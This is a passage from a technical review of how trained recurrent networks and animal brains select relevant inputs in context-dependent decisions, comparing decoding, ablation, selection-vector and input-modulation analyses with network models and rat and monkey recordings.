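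A linear decoder could read everything, including the width, from networks trained with little noise and a small penalty on activity. The width became hard to decode when either was increased. With moderate amounts of both, the colour also became hard to decode before the shape appeared, when the network didn't yet need it. All of these networks performed about equally well. Stroud and colleagues attribute the suppression of early colour to activity below the units' thresholds, which firing rates don't reveal. Similarly, the colour node's drive in the two-node example varies while its activity stays at zero. As monkeys learned the same task, their recorded prefrontal activity became more like that of the networks that carried the least irrelevant information.

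Here the amount of irrelevant information in a network depended on the noise and the penalty used in training, even when the task and the network's performance stayed the same. Langdon and Engel expect the circuit to depend on such settings too. Their 200 networks differed only in their random starting weights, so the agreement among them doesn't show how the circuit would change with less noise or a smaller penalty. Fitting latent circuits to networks trained with different noise levels and penalties would show how much of the suppression the task itself requires.

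## Does removing a decoded axis impair the network?

Langdon and Engel added activity along their axes to see whether the network's choices changed. In the opposite experiment, ablation, researchers remove the activity along an axis and test whether the network can still do the task. Saha and colleagues ablated axes from which they could decode motion, colour and context in ten networks trained on the context-dependent task, and performance hardly changed.

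### Removing a direction at every step

For a direction $v$ of length 1, ablation replaces the state $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\, v$$

The new state has no component along $v$, and everything at right angles to $v$ stays as it was.

In an RNN, the next update can put activity back along $v$, so Saha and colleagues repeat the removal at every time step. The network then can't carry information along $v$ from one step to the next. If it accumulated evidence along $v$ alone, its choice would depend only on the last moment of the stimulus.

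### Accurate decoding, no effect

Each of the ten networks had 256 hyperbolic tangent units and received the cue as a single input of +1 or −1. The noisy stimulus lasted 40 steps. Excluding trials on which the relevant input averaged zero, the networks answered about 87% of trials correctly under either cue.

Saha and colleagues used regression to decode each task variable from the units' activity at the last step of the stimulus. R-squared was 0.77 for motion, 0.76 for colour and above 0.999 for context. The motion and colour axes were nearly at right angles. Removing any one axis at every step changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. They conclude that these axes carry information but aren't necessary, and that the computation takes place in a higher-dimensional subspace.

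The networks still had the cue information after the ablation. Without it, a network could get at most about 79% of these trials right, even with perfect information about both stimuli, because it would be at chance whenever motion and colour disagreed. Accuracy stayed near 87% after the removal of an axis that predicts the cue almost perfectly. The networks also still had motion information, since they couldn't have kept answering motion trials correctly without it. So the networks do use these variables, despite the null results. Either the ablation left enough of each signal in the state, or the signal reached the choice by another route.

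### What is left after the ablation

Saha and colleagues call their baseline TDR, but they predict the variable from the units, which gives a decoding axis, whereas the original TDR gives encoding axes. The difference matters in the two-unit example, where the units' activities are $s+n$ and $n$, and the axis $(1,-1)$ decodes $s$ perfectly. Removing that direction leaves both units with the same activity, $n + s/2$. Its covariance with $s$ is 0.5 and its variance is 1.25, so a new decoder would still have an R-squared of $0.5^2/1.25 = 0.2$. Removing the encoding axis $(1,0)$ leaves activities of 0 and $n$, which contain no information about $s$.

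This holds for any number of units. If $c$ lists each unit's covariance with $s$, the covariances after the ablation are $c - (v \cdot c)\,v$. They are all zero when $v$ points along $c$, which is the encoding axis for a single variable. No linear decoder can then do better than guessing the average value of $s$. Removing a decoding axis has this effect only if it coincides with the encoding axis.

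A decoding axis can also lie in a direction along which activity barely varies, so removing it changes the activity very little. Jiang (2026) checks for this in *Refit the Probe* by comparing the variance along the probe's direction with the variance along random directions. In one pretrained model, fine-tuned to report whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, the probe's direction had no more variance than a random one. Removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, but the model lost almost all of its ability to do the task when Jiang removed a larger subspace.

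Removing an encoding axis can still leave information about a variable in the network, because the pattern that the variable produces can depend on the context. In the two-coordinate system from the discussion of selection vectors, a motion pulse of strength $m$ led after two steps to $(0.75m, 0.25m)$ in context A and $(0, 0.25m)$ in context B. Removing the direction of the average pattern leaves roughly $(0.12m, -0.17m)$ in A and exactly the opposite in B. A decoder fitted to both contexts together would detect no motion, but a network that has the context cue could still use the remaining motion signal.

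### Copies of the signal

An axis that strongly encodes a variable may be only one of several places where the network holds that variable. Jiang gives the simplest case, a state $(y, y)$ that contains the same variable twice. If a probe reads only the first coordinate and we remove that coordinate, a probe refitted to the new states reads $y$ just as well from the second. Whether behaviour suffers depends on which coordinate the rest of the network reads. A drop in task accuracy therefore doesn't show that the variable is gone, and the network may still need the variable even if accuracy stays the same.

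Jiang removed one direction and refitted the probes in five architectures, including two kinds of gated RNN, on three tasks with four training runs each. The new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. In a Transformer that had to report how deeply brackets were nested, removing one direction reduced task accuracy by almost a third, yet the refitted probe did as well as the original. Refitting takes one regression, and it would have shown how much motion information remained in the networks of Saha and colleagues.

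To erase a variable more thoroughly, Jiang uses iterative nullspace projection, which fits a probe, removes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. Removing many directions is harmful in itself, so Jiang compares the effect with that of removing random subspaces of the same size. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy after the erasure, but less than 3% after random subspaces were removed. This is much better evidence that the models need the erased subspaces. However, the procedure can remove more than the variable. In the two-unit example, it removes $(1,-1)$ and then $(1,1)$, which deletes $n$ as well, although removing $(1,0)$ alone would have erased $s$.

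*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) reports a similar null result in a recurrent network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. Probes decoded with about 90% accuracy whether, for example, the current Sudoku solution broke a rule. Removing the probes' directions had no more effect than removing random ones. Setting one entire state to zero at every step lowered the share of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points, so the network did depend on that state.

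Their maze results show that the measure of performance also matters. The same ablation hardly changed the share of correct cells but lowered the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage points. Accuracy on a two-choice task can also miss changes, because it depends only on the sign of the output. If an ablation halves both the motion signal and the noise, every choice stays the same. Comparing the outputs trial by trial would reveal the change.

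### The input comes back

Ablation changes the state but not the input term $W_{in} u$, which enters at every update. The cue therefore keeps shifting the units' drives, which changes their slopes. New motion evidence also keeps arriving, and some of it may reach the choice direction before the next ablation.

In the second version of the two-coordinate system, choice starts at 1 after a motion pulse, then rises to 2 in context A, where motion is relevant, and returns to 0 in context B, where colour is relevant. If we set the motion coordinate to zero right after the pulse, choice stays at 1 in both contexts. In context A, the evidence has half its usual effect but still favours the correct answer. In context B, irrelevant motion now has a lasting effect on choice, because the system was using the motion signal to cancel the pulse's initial effect. Removing the motion axis in this system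 would therefore harm decisions about colour more than decisions about motion.

Saha and colleagues saw no such damage, so this mechanism probably doesn't depend on the axes they removed. Any of the other explanations could account for their result: removing the decoding axis may leave some of the signal in place, the network may hold a second copy, or the input may restore the signal. These may well act together.

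One further ablation would help to separate them. The formula of Haufe and colleagues converts a fitted decoder $w$ into an encoding pattern $a = Cw/(w \cdot Cw)$, with $C$ the covariance matrix. We can measure the signal with $w$ and subtract it along $a$:

$$h' = h - \big(w \cdot (h - \bar h)\big)\, a$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average state. In the two-unit example, this ablation turns $(s+n, n)$ into $(n, n)$, which erases $s$ and keeps $n$. If it also left accuracy unchanged in the trained networks, the choice of decoding axis could not be the whole explanation.

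### Subspaces learned for each task

Saha and colleagues then looked for larger subspaces whose removal would impair one task and spare the other. They trained an invertible matrix $Q$ so that $z = Qh$ splits into a motion block, a colour block and a residual. A linear readout of the motion block had to give the correct answer on motion trials, and a linear readout of the colour block had to do so on colour trials. To test the split, they ran the network on new trials and, at every step, computed $z$, set one block to zero and converted back to $h$ with $Q^{-1}$.

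| Removed | Accuracy on motion trials | Accuracy on colour trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion subspace | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour subspace | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Residual | 0.724 | 0.720 |

Removing the motion subspace reduced the networks' accuracy to chance on motion trials, but by less than four percentage points on colour trials. Removing the colour subspace had the reverse effect. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation. It is stronger evidence than a single impairment, which could occur just because one task is easier to disrupt than the other.

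To measure it, Saha and colleagues define a double dissociation index (DDI). Let $\Delta_i^{sel}$ be the drop in accuracy on task $i$ when its own subspace is removed, and $\Delta_i^{col}$ the drop on task $i$ when the other task's subspace is removed. Then

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\; \min(\Delta_1^{sel}, \Delta_2^{sel}) - \max(\Delta_1^{col}, \Delta_2^{col})\big)$$

The accuracies in the table give intended drops of 0.364 and 0.314 and unintended drops of 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. A perfect dissociation would in principle give an index of 1, but a network that starts at 87% accuracy and falls to guessing can't score above about 0.37, so the observed value is about three-quarters of the achievable maximum. An index of zero is ambiguous because it can mean that neither removal did any harm or that both harmed everything.

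A flexible enough matrix might produce a dissociation in any network, so Saha and colleagues ran two controls. For each learned map, they tried 100 random maps with the same singular values, which stretch activity space by the same amounts but in random directions. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009. They also trained new maps on shuffled answers, which averaged 0.010. The maps trained on the real answers averaged 0.261 in the same comparison, and no control map matched the learned map for its network. The dissociation therefore depends on how activity in these networks relates to the two tasks.

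### Why only non-orthogonal maps worked

Saha and colleagues also tried sorting the units into groups and rotating activity space. Neither method raised the index much above zero, whether they allowed 2 dimensions per task or 50. Only maps that could also stretch and shear the space did, and with these the index rose until each task had about 15 to 20 dimensions.

With a rotation, the ablation measures a signal and subtracts it along the same direction. With a general invertible map, the two directions can differ. In the two-unit example, the ablation can measure $s$ with $(1,-1)$ and subtract it along $(1,0)$, or measure $n$ with $(0,1)$ and subtract it along $(1,1)$. If one task depended on $s$ and the other on $n$, this would give a perfect double dissociation. No rotation could do this, because a rotation's axes are perpendicular and the patterns that $s$ and $n$ produce are 45 degrees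 apart.

The same may be true of the trained networks. Motion and colour both push the state along the choice direction when they are relevant, so their patterns probably overlap, even though their decoding axes were nearly at right angles. If so, a non-orthogonal map succeeds where the single axes fail partly because of its number of dimensions and partly because it can measure a variable along one set of directions and subtract it along another.

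The learned subspaces also differ from the single axes in what they predict. The regression predicted motion strength on all trials, while the motion block had to give the correct answer only on motion trials. The block may therefore contain the network's decision on those trials more than the incoming motion signal, which would fit Krause and colleagues' finding that weight dimensions from one context work poorly in the other. In that case, the result is a dissociation between two tasks and doesn't show where the network represents motion when motion is irrelevant.

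Removing the residual hurt both tasks about equally. Saha and colleagues think the residual contains information that the tasks share or that duplicates what is in the other blocks. This information could be the cue. With this much input noise, a network that added motion and colour perfectly but ignored the cue would be right on about 75% of trials, close to the observed 72%. Looking separately at trials on which motion and colour disagree would test this, since nearly all the errors should occur on those trials.

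The method doesn't always find a dissociation. Saha and colleagues applied it to networks trained on 11 tasks at once. In those with hyperbolic tangent units, the index for two unrelated tasks was 0.00 when they removed groups of units, 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with a general linear map. For pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, the index was never above about 0.05. They kept the version of each map that did best on a stand-in for the index, so these figures are for the best separation they could find.

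Removing several dimensions can have a large effect in other recurrent networks too. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), agents that normally took about 250 steps to settle on a solution needed only about 50 when they started with the internal state from a solved episode. Randomising the state's most strongly correlated dimensions, found by canonical correlation analysis, raised the number back to about 250.

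### Which directions can have an effect

For low-rank networks, theory tells us which removals can matter. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, study networks in which the recurrent drive depends on a few numbers $\kappa$. With one such number,

$$\tau \frac{dr}{dt} = -r + \tanh(m\,\kappa + W_{in} u + b), \qquad \kappa = \frac{n \cdot r}{N}$$

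Removing $v$ from the state changes $\kappa$ by

$$\Delta\kappa = -\frac{(r \cdot v)(n \cdot v)}{N}$$

Removing $v$ affects the computation only if there is activity along $v$ and $v$ overlaps with $n$. Accurate decoding doesn't guarantee that this activity is large or that the overlap is nonzero.

Dinc and colleagues prove that a perturbation at right angles to $n$ decays exponentially without ever changing $\kappa$. With $K$ such numbers there are $K$ vectors like $n$, and only perturbations with a component in the space they span can alter the computation, however many dimensions the activity fills. They also prove that the activity outside this space still varies with $\kappa$. A decoder can therefore recover the network's internal variables from activity that we could remove without consequences. (The network's output could still change if the output weights read from that activity.)

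A single unit can likewise respond to $\kappa$ without influencing it. Dinc and colleagues took a network that remembers two bits and added 100 units with nonzero entries in the vectors $m$ but zeros in the vectors $n$. The new units responded to the stored bits just as the original ones did. The researchers then added random connections among all the units, with about twice the spread of the structured weights. Pushing the original units changed the memory, but pushing the added units left it intact, even though they now had strong connections to the others.

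Training alone rarely produced such units. In networks that had learned to remember three bits, nearly all the units that responded to the memory also helped to maintain it. This kind of redundancy may therefore be more common in brains than in small networks trained on one task. That makes it a less likely explanation for Saha and colleagues' null results, although their networks had no constraint on rank and performed a different task.

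### When the ablation itself causes the damage

An ablation can also impair a network that doesn't use the variable, by putting it into states it doesn't normally reach. Suppose activity along $v$ is $2 + 0.1m$, where the motion strength $m$ lies between −1 and 1, and a rectified unit has a drive of 1 minus this activity. The drive stays between −1.1 and −0.9, so the unit is silent and the motion signal along $v$ has no effect. Setting the activity along $v$ to zero raises the drive to 1, and the unit starts firing. This may well disrupt the choice, and if it does, we would wrongly conclude that the network uses the motion signal along $v$.

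Replacing the component with its average instead of zero avoids the problem here because the drive stays at −1, but it doesn't always help. The cue is either +1 or −1, so the average along a context axis lies halfway between two values that occur, at a point the network's state may never reach during the stimulus.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmless departures from natural activity, which do not affect the later computation, from "pernicious" ones, which activate hidden pathways. In one example, each state has four coordinates. Class A consists of $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and class B of $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. Three rectified units receive these states as input, and the network answers "A" if any of the units is active. The third unit's drive is the sum of the first two coordinates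 minus the sum of the last two, which is not positive for any of the four states.

A common intervention adds the difference between the class averages, here $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to a state from class B. The first state becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the network now gives the expected answer, "A". But it does so using only the third unit, which has a value of 0.5 and which no natural state activates.

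Non-orthogonal ablations need particular care. If the measuring direction $w$ has length 1 and the subtracted pattern $p$ satisfies $w \cdot p = 1$, then $p$ has length 1 divided by the cosine of the angle between them. When $w$ and $p$ are almost at right angles, removing even a tiny amount of activity along $w$ changes the state a lot. Saha and colleagues limited how unevenly their maps could stretch the space, which reduces this risk. The double dissociation is also some evidence against general disruption, which we would expect to impair both tasks, but it can't rule out a hidden pathway that happens to affect only one of them.

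Measuring how far the altered state lies from natural ones can fail to detect an intervention that succeeds through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the researchers could switch them off and see which successful interventions had depended on them. They scored each detection method by how often it ranked one of these interventions above one that worked by the natural route, where 0.5 is guessing. On a task about gendered pronouns, the distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46, because interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activity than the others.

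The intervention's later effects were more informative. Liu and Chen ran the model again while keeping each later unit within its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range, but between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The test would be easy to adapt to an RNN by recording each unit's range at each time step on intact trials and keeping the unit within that range after the ablation. If the impairment then disappeared, it would probably have come from the unnatural state rather than the loss of the variable.

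## Can different mechanisms give the same decoded picture?

Even if an ablation shows that a network needs its motion signal, we still have to explain why that signal affects the choice in one context but not in the other. Near a line attractor, the lasting effect of an input pulse $i$ is $s \cdot i$, where $s$ is the selection vector, so the cue can change the effect by changing either $s$ or $i$. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that there are therefore three ways of doing the task, and that networks using different ones look much the same when plotted along task axes.

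### Three ways to ignore an input

Take one input, such as motion, and call the context in which it is relevant A and the other one B. The difference between its effects in the two contexts is

$$s_A \cdot i_A - s_B \cdot i_B = \bar s \cdot \Delta i + \Delta s \cdot \bar i$$

where a bar means the average over the two contexts and $\Delta$ means the value in A minus the value in B. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives back the left, whatever the four vectors are. The real assumptions are that the dynamics near the line attractor are close to linear and that the attractor points the same way in both contexts. (For attractors that rotate with the context, there is an extension with four terms.)

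Pagan and colleagues call the term $\Delta s \cdot \bar i$ selection vector modulation, in which the recurrent dynamics treat the same pulse differently in the two contexts. They call the term $\bar s \cdot \Delta i$ input modulation, in which the pulse itself moves the state differently. They split input modulation into direct input modulation, which comes from the part of $\Delta i$ along the line attractor, and indirect input modulation, which comes from the part at right angles to it. If $\rho$ is the unit vector along the attractor, and we scale both selection vectors so that $s \cdot \rho = 1$, the direct part is $\rho \cdot \Delta i$.

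The two-coordinate system of choice and motion can do the task in all three ways. In context A, we keep the matrix $M_A$, whose selection vector is $(1, 1)$, and the pulse $(0, 1)$. Motion then takes the values 1, 0.5, 0.25, while choice takes the values 0, 0.5, 0.75, approaching 1. The table gives three versions of context B. The first uses the original matrix $M_B$, and the other two keep $M_A$ but change the pulse.

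| Change in context B | Motion in B | Choice in B | Choice in A minus choice in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector becomes (1, 0) | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0; limit 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.75; limit 1 |
| Pulse becomes (−1, 1) | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | −1, −0.5, −0.25; limit 0 | 1, 1, 1; limit 1 |
| Pulse becomes (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0; limit 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.75; limit 1 |

In the first two rows, the motion readout is the same at every step and choice ends at 0. The rows differ only in their early choice activity. The pulse $(-1, 1)$ first pushes the state towards the opposite choice, and the motion coordinate then brings it back. For this pulse, $\Delta i$ is $(1, 0)$, which lies along the choice axis, so the input modulation is purely direct. In the third row, $\Delta i$ is $(0, 1)$ and the modulation is purely indirect. The irrelevant input never enters the network, so the motion readout is zero, as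 the early-filtering hypothesis would predict.

However, indirect input modulation doesn't have to remove the motion readout. Suppose the system has a third coordinate that also halves at each step but doesn't feed into choice, so the selection vector is $(1, 1, 0)$ in both contexts. Let the motion pulse be $(0, 1, 3)$ in context A and $(0, 0, 3)$ in context B. A decoder that divides the third coordinate by 3 gives 1, 0.5, 0.25 in both contexts, while choice goes to 1 in A and stays at 0 in B. Both readouts now match the first row of the table exactly. The two pulses are only 18 degrees apart and differ in length by about 5%, so even axes fitted separately in each context would look nearly stable.

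The size of the response can also be misleading. In the second row, the irrelevant pulse $(-1, 1)$ is 41% longer than the relevant pulse $(0, 1)$, yet it has no lasting effect. Some studies have treated a weaker irrelevant signal in decision-making areas as evidence of early filtering. Pagan and colleagues dispute this inference with a similar counterexample, in which the smaller input has the larger effect on the choice.

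### Two linear descriptions of one network

Mante and colleagues concluded that their trained network changes its selection vector with context. Their method could not have given any other answer, as Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023) explain in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks*. Let $x$ and $r$ be small deviations of the internal states and the activities from a fixed point, and let $D$ again hold the slopes of $f$ there. For a network without a leak,

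$$x_{t+1} = W D\, x_t + u_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = D W r_t + D u_t$$

Since $r = Dx$, the second equation is the first multiplied by $D$, and both describe the same trajectories. But the cue acts by changing $D$. In the first equation, the form used in 2013, the input is always $u$, so any effect of the cue has to appear in the recurrent dynamics. In the second, the cue also changes the input, $Du$.

The two selection vectors are related by $s_x = D s_r$, so $s_x \cdot u = s_r \cdot D u$. The input therefore has the same lasting effect in both descriptions, and only the way we divide up that effect differs, as in the two-node circuit with a colour node and a choice node.

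To see whether the 2013 conclusion depended on this choice, Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of 100 hyperbolic tangent units on a version of the task with brief pulses of evidence, and linearised the activities. The networks still clustered near pure selection vector modulation. So the conclusion holds for networks trained this way, although the original analysis did not test it.

*RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) avoids linearising around fixed points. The method tracks the direction in which a small change in each input moves the state, and compares this direction with the activity pattern that the recurrent weights amplify most. At first both inputs are partly aligned with this pattern. The relevant input then becomes more aligned with it and the irrelevant input less. This confirms that alignment between inputs and recurrent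 weights also matters far from fixed points. But the comparison doesn't distinguish between the mechanisms, because the weight matrix is the same in both contexts and any effect of the cue must appear as a change in the inputs' directions.

### Networks built to use a chosen mechanism

Trained networks covered only a small part of the possible range, so Pagan and colleagues built networks to cover the rest. They took a trained network and replaced only its sensory input weights $w$. The sensory inputs are off at the fixed points, so changing $w$ does not alter the fixed points, slopes or selection vectors.

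A pulse changes each unit's activity by its input weight times its slope. If $g$ lists the slopes in a given context and $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, then $i = g \odot w$. Each of the three terms becomes a dot product of $w$ with a vector that can be computed from the trained network. For selection vector modulation,

$$\Delta s \cdot \bar i = w \cdot (\Delta s \odot \bar g)$$

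To get a network that uses only this mechanism, they chose $w$ to align as closely as possible with $\Delta s \odot \bar g$ while staying perpendicular to the vectors for the other two terms. They also kept $w$ perpendicular to $s_B \odot g_B$ so that an irrelevant pulse has no lasting effect. Mixtures of such solutions give any combination of the three mechanisms, and the mechanism can differ between the two stimulus features.

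Networks from across this range did the task well. TDR gave qualitatively similar plots for all of them, with the irrelevant input clearly visible, as in the monkeys. This is strong evidence against inferring the mechanism from a TDR plot, because the researchers knew each network's mechanism and the plots did not reveal it. Recurrent weights alone do not determine the mechanism, since the same recurrent weights can produce all three mechanisms with different input weights.

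Pagan and colleagues use the decomposition to classify the idealised inhibitory circuit of Langdon and Engel as pure indirect input modulation, and the 2013 network, as originally analysed, as pure selection vector modulation. Both networks belong to the same family of solutions, so finding either solution in a trained network gives no reason to expect it in a brain.

### Pulses of sound and the choices of rats

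The last column of the table suggests an experiment to distinguish direct input modulation from the other two mechanisms. With direct input modulation, the responses to relevant and irrelevant pulses differ along the choice axis immediately and by a constant amount, whereas with either of the other mechanisms the difference starts at zero and grows. The experiment requires stimuli with precisely known timing, which the moving dots did not provide.

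Pagan and colleagues trained rats to listen to 1.3-second sequences of very short tones, played at random times at an average rate of 40 per second. Each tone came from the left or the right and was either low or high. In the location context, the rat had to turn towards the side that played more tones. In the frequency context, it had to turn right if more tones were high and left if more were low. Most rats needed two to five months of training, after which they could switch rules within the first four trials of a new block.

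The researchers recorded 3,495 units from seven rats. Most were in the frontal orienting fields, which may correspond to the area recorded in the monkeys, and others were in the medial prefrontal cortex. Silencing the frontal orienting fields in three other rats impaired performance. TDR plots of the recordings resembled the monkeys', and the irrelevant feature again stayed visible. The choice axes from the two contexts were on average only 1.6 degrees apart, which supports the assumption that the contexts share a choice direction.

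To estimate how activity responds to a single pulse, the researchers regressed each unit's activity on the pulses from the preceding 0.65 seconds, separately for each feature and context. The regression also included choice, context and time in the trial. They projected the estimated responses onto the choice axis, subtracted the response in the irrelevant context from the response in the relevant one, and fitted a straight line to the difference. A slope near zero indicates direct input modulation. In the engineered networks, the slope closely tracked the true share of direct input modulation.

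The rats differed a good deal. In some cases the difference between contexts appeared at once, and in others it built up gradually. A rat's slope for location did not predict its slope for frequency, so even one animal may handle the two features differently.

If position along the choice axis determines behaviour, the timing should affect choices too. In the two-coordinate example, if the system commits to a choice two steps after a pulse, context makes a difference of 1 under direct input modulation and 0.75 under selection vector modulation. If the system commits immediately after the pulse, these differences are 1 and 0. Context should therefore have little effect on how rats with a gradual neural difference weigh the last pulses, and a larger effect on how they weigh earlier ones.

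The researchers measured this by predicting each rat's choices from the evidence in 26 successive time bins. They compared the slope of the behavioural difference between contexts with the slope of the neural difference. Across both features in all seven rats, the correlation was −0.73, negative as the theory predicts. They used pulses from the first half of the stimulus for the neural measure and from the second half for the behavioural measure, so chance patterns in the same pulses can't explain the result. However, the sample is small, and for each feature alone the correlation was −0.71, with only P < 0.1.

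The correlation is good evidence that position along the choice axis drives behaviour and that the rats differ in how quickly context takes effect. It is much weaker evidence about the mechanism in rats with a gradual difference, because indirect input modulation and selection vector modulation would produce the same time course. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that recurrent dynamics too fast for their measurements to resolve could look like direct input modulation.

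### Selection through an intermediate variable

*Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* tries to separate the two gradual mechanisms. It starts with rank-one networks, in which one of them is impossible. If we linearise the activities of such a network, with the time constant set to 1, the matrix is $M = -I + D m\, n^{\top}/N$, and

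$$n^{\top} M = \left(\frac{n \cdot D m}{N} - 1\right) n^{\top}$$

So $n$ is a left eigenvector whatever the slopes in $D$ are. The cue can't rotate the selection vector, so it can select inputs only by changing $D u$. It can still rotate the selection vector for the internal states, because that vector's entries include the slopes. In 100 trained rank-one networks, $D u$ changed direction while the selection vector did not, as the proof implies.

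For the selection vector to change, some of the input has to take a detour. The researchers built a rank-three network by hand in which each sensory input drives an intermediate variable, and the intermediate variable drives the decision. Write $E$ for the effective strength of each link, which depends on the units' slopes and hence on the cue. If an input can also reach the decision without the detour, its total effect is

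$$E_{total} = E_{in \to dec} + E_{in \to mid}\, E_{mid \to dec}$$

A change in either link from the input counts as input modulation, and a change in $E_{mid \to dec}$ counts as selection vector modulation. Suppose that when the input becomes irrelevant, the direct link falls from 0.4 to 0, $E_{mid \to dec}$ falls from 0.6 to 0, and the link from the input to the intermediate variable stays at 1. The total effect falls from 1 to 0, and selection vector modulation accounts for 60% of the change. In the hand-built network, only $E_{mid \to dec}$ changed, so selection vector modulation accounted for 100% of the change.

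TDR gave indistinguishable plots for the rank-one and rank-three networks. TDR has axes only for task variables, so it has none for the intermediate variable. The plots also don't show which link the cue has weakened.

But the indirect route through the intermediate variable takes longer. The input's own trace starts to decay immediately after a pulse, while the intermediate variable rises, peaks one time constant later and then decays. The researchers looked for such delayed responses in fully connected networks of 128 units. They estimated each unit's response to a pulse, as in the rat study, and decomposed the responses into a few patterns over time. They found one persistent pattern and several transient ones. The share of the transient variance outside the first transient pattern had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true share of selection vector modulation.

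The stable rank of the weight matrix correlated about as well with the share of selection vector modulation, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and it is close to 1 when one direction dominates. The researchers varied it by training networks with 20 different penalties on large weights, and strong penalties produced networks more like the rank-one case. The preference for selection vector modulation in the 1,000 networks of Pagan and colleagues may therefore depend partly on their starting weights and the absence of a strong penalty.

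The activity index works only if the variance it measures is related to the task. The researchers doubled the size of some trained networks by adding a second population that had its own activity but no connection to the first. This left the mechanism unchanged but made the index unreliable. Trained networks contained little activity unrelated to the task, but brain areas probably contain a lot, so the researchers don't expect the index to work as well on brain recordings.

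### Two linear models of the monkey recordings

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues took the question back to the 2013 recordings by fitting models to the monkeys' activity instead of training networks on the task. Each model has a small hidden state $x$, which evolves linearly and from which the model reconstructs the recorded responses $y$:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t$$

In one version of the model, the recurrent matrix $A$ could differ between contexts while $B$, which sends the motion and colour inputs into the hidden state, was fixed. In the other, $A$ was fixed and $B$ could differ. The researchers inferred the inputs $u_t$ from the data instead of assuming their form, and penalised strong inputs so that inputs alone wouldn't drive the fitted activity.

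The two versions predicted held-out conditions about equally well. In monkey A, they used 16 and 18 hidden dimensions and captured about 27% of the variance of the unsmoothed responses, many of which were weak and noisy. A much more flexible model did hardly any better, so the two versions probably didn't perform equally well just because both were too inflexible. A version that could change only its starting state between contexts did substantially worse. The inputs or the recurrent dynamics must therefore change between contexts to account for the recordings, but the recordings don't show which.

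The version with changing inputs needed only modest changes to reproduce the TDR trajectories. Irrelevant motion was on average 38% weaker than relevant motion, and irrelevant colour was 22% weaker than relevant colour. The motion and colour directions turned by about 33 and 25 degrees. Such changes can be enough because their effect depends on how much the input changes along the directions the recurrent dynamics select, as in the three-coordinate example. The changes in strength are within the range of some reported effects of attention on sensory areas. Since Mante and colleagues found no consistent effect of context in monkey A's middle temporal area, the change in the motion signal would probably have to arise on the way to prefrontal cortex or inside it.

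Soldado-Magraner and colleagues also fitted both versions to simulated activity from a trained RNN whose inputs were known to be fixed. Both again fitted equally well, although one necessarily described the inputs incorrectly. That version needed a very large number of hidden dimensions and extreme amplification, which might have been a warning sign. Neither version had these features when fitted to the monkey data.

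The models do differ in how they respond to a disturbance. When the researchers simulated a brief push to the activity, the model with changing recurrence often amplified the push before it decayed, while in the model with changing inputs the push only decayed. This difference was consistent over 100 fits of each version, but it was clear only in the response of the whole population. The effect along the decision axis, averaged over the fits, hardly differed between the models. Briefly switching off the motion or colour signal, which would be much easier to do in an animal, also produced only subtle differences.

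A third version, in which both $A$ and $B$ could change, fitted equally well, and its responses to pushes fell between those of the other two. An experiment may therefore find a mixture of the two mechanisms.

### Measurements that separate the mechanisms

The decomposition implies what one has to measure. For activities near a line attractor, the pure mechanisms predict the following.

| Measurement in both contexts | Direct input | Indirect input | Selection vector |
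|---|---|---|---|
| Position along the choice axis just after a pulse | Differs | Same | Same |
| Whole state just after a pulse | Differs along the choice axis | Differs at right angles to it | Same |
| Lasting effect of adding the same activity | Same | Same | Differs |

The first measurement requires only precise pulse timing and a choice axis, which is why it was possible in rats. The second requires following the state in many directions before the recurrent dynamics transform the pulse. Finding a difference this way also doesn't show that it affects the choice, because a change in the input does so only if it overlaps with $\bar s$.

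The third measurement estimates the selection vector. In an RNN with 100 units, one can start at the same fixed point 100 times, raise a different unit's activity slightly each time, and record how far along the line attractor the state ends up. These 100 numbers, each divided by the size of the increase, are the entries of $s$. Repeating this in the other context gives $\Delta s$.

The effect of a perturbation depends on whether it adds activity or input current. In a rank-one network, adding the same pattern to the activities has the same lasting effect in both contexts, apart from any change in the scale of the line attractor. Adding the same pattern of current generally has different effects, because each unit's slope determines how much the current changes its activity. Electrical or optical stimulation of neurons acts more like added current, so a different effect in the two contexts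 would not by itself prove that the selection vector of the activities had changed.

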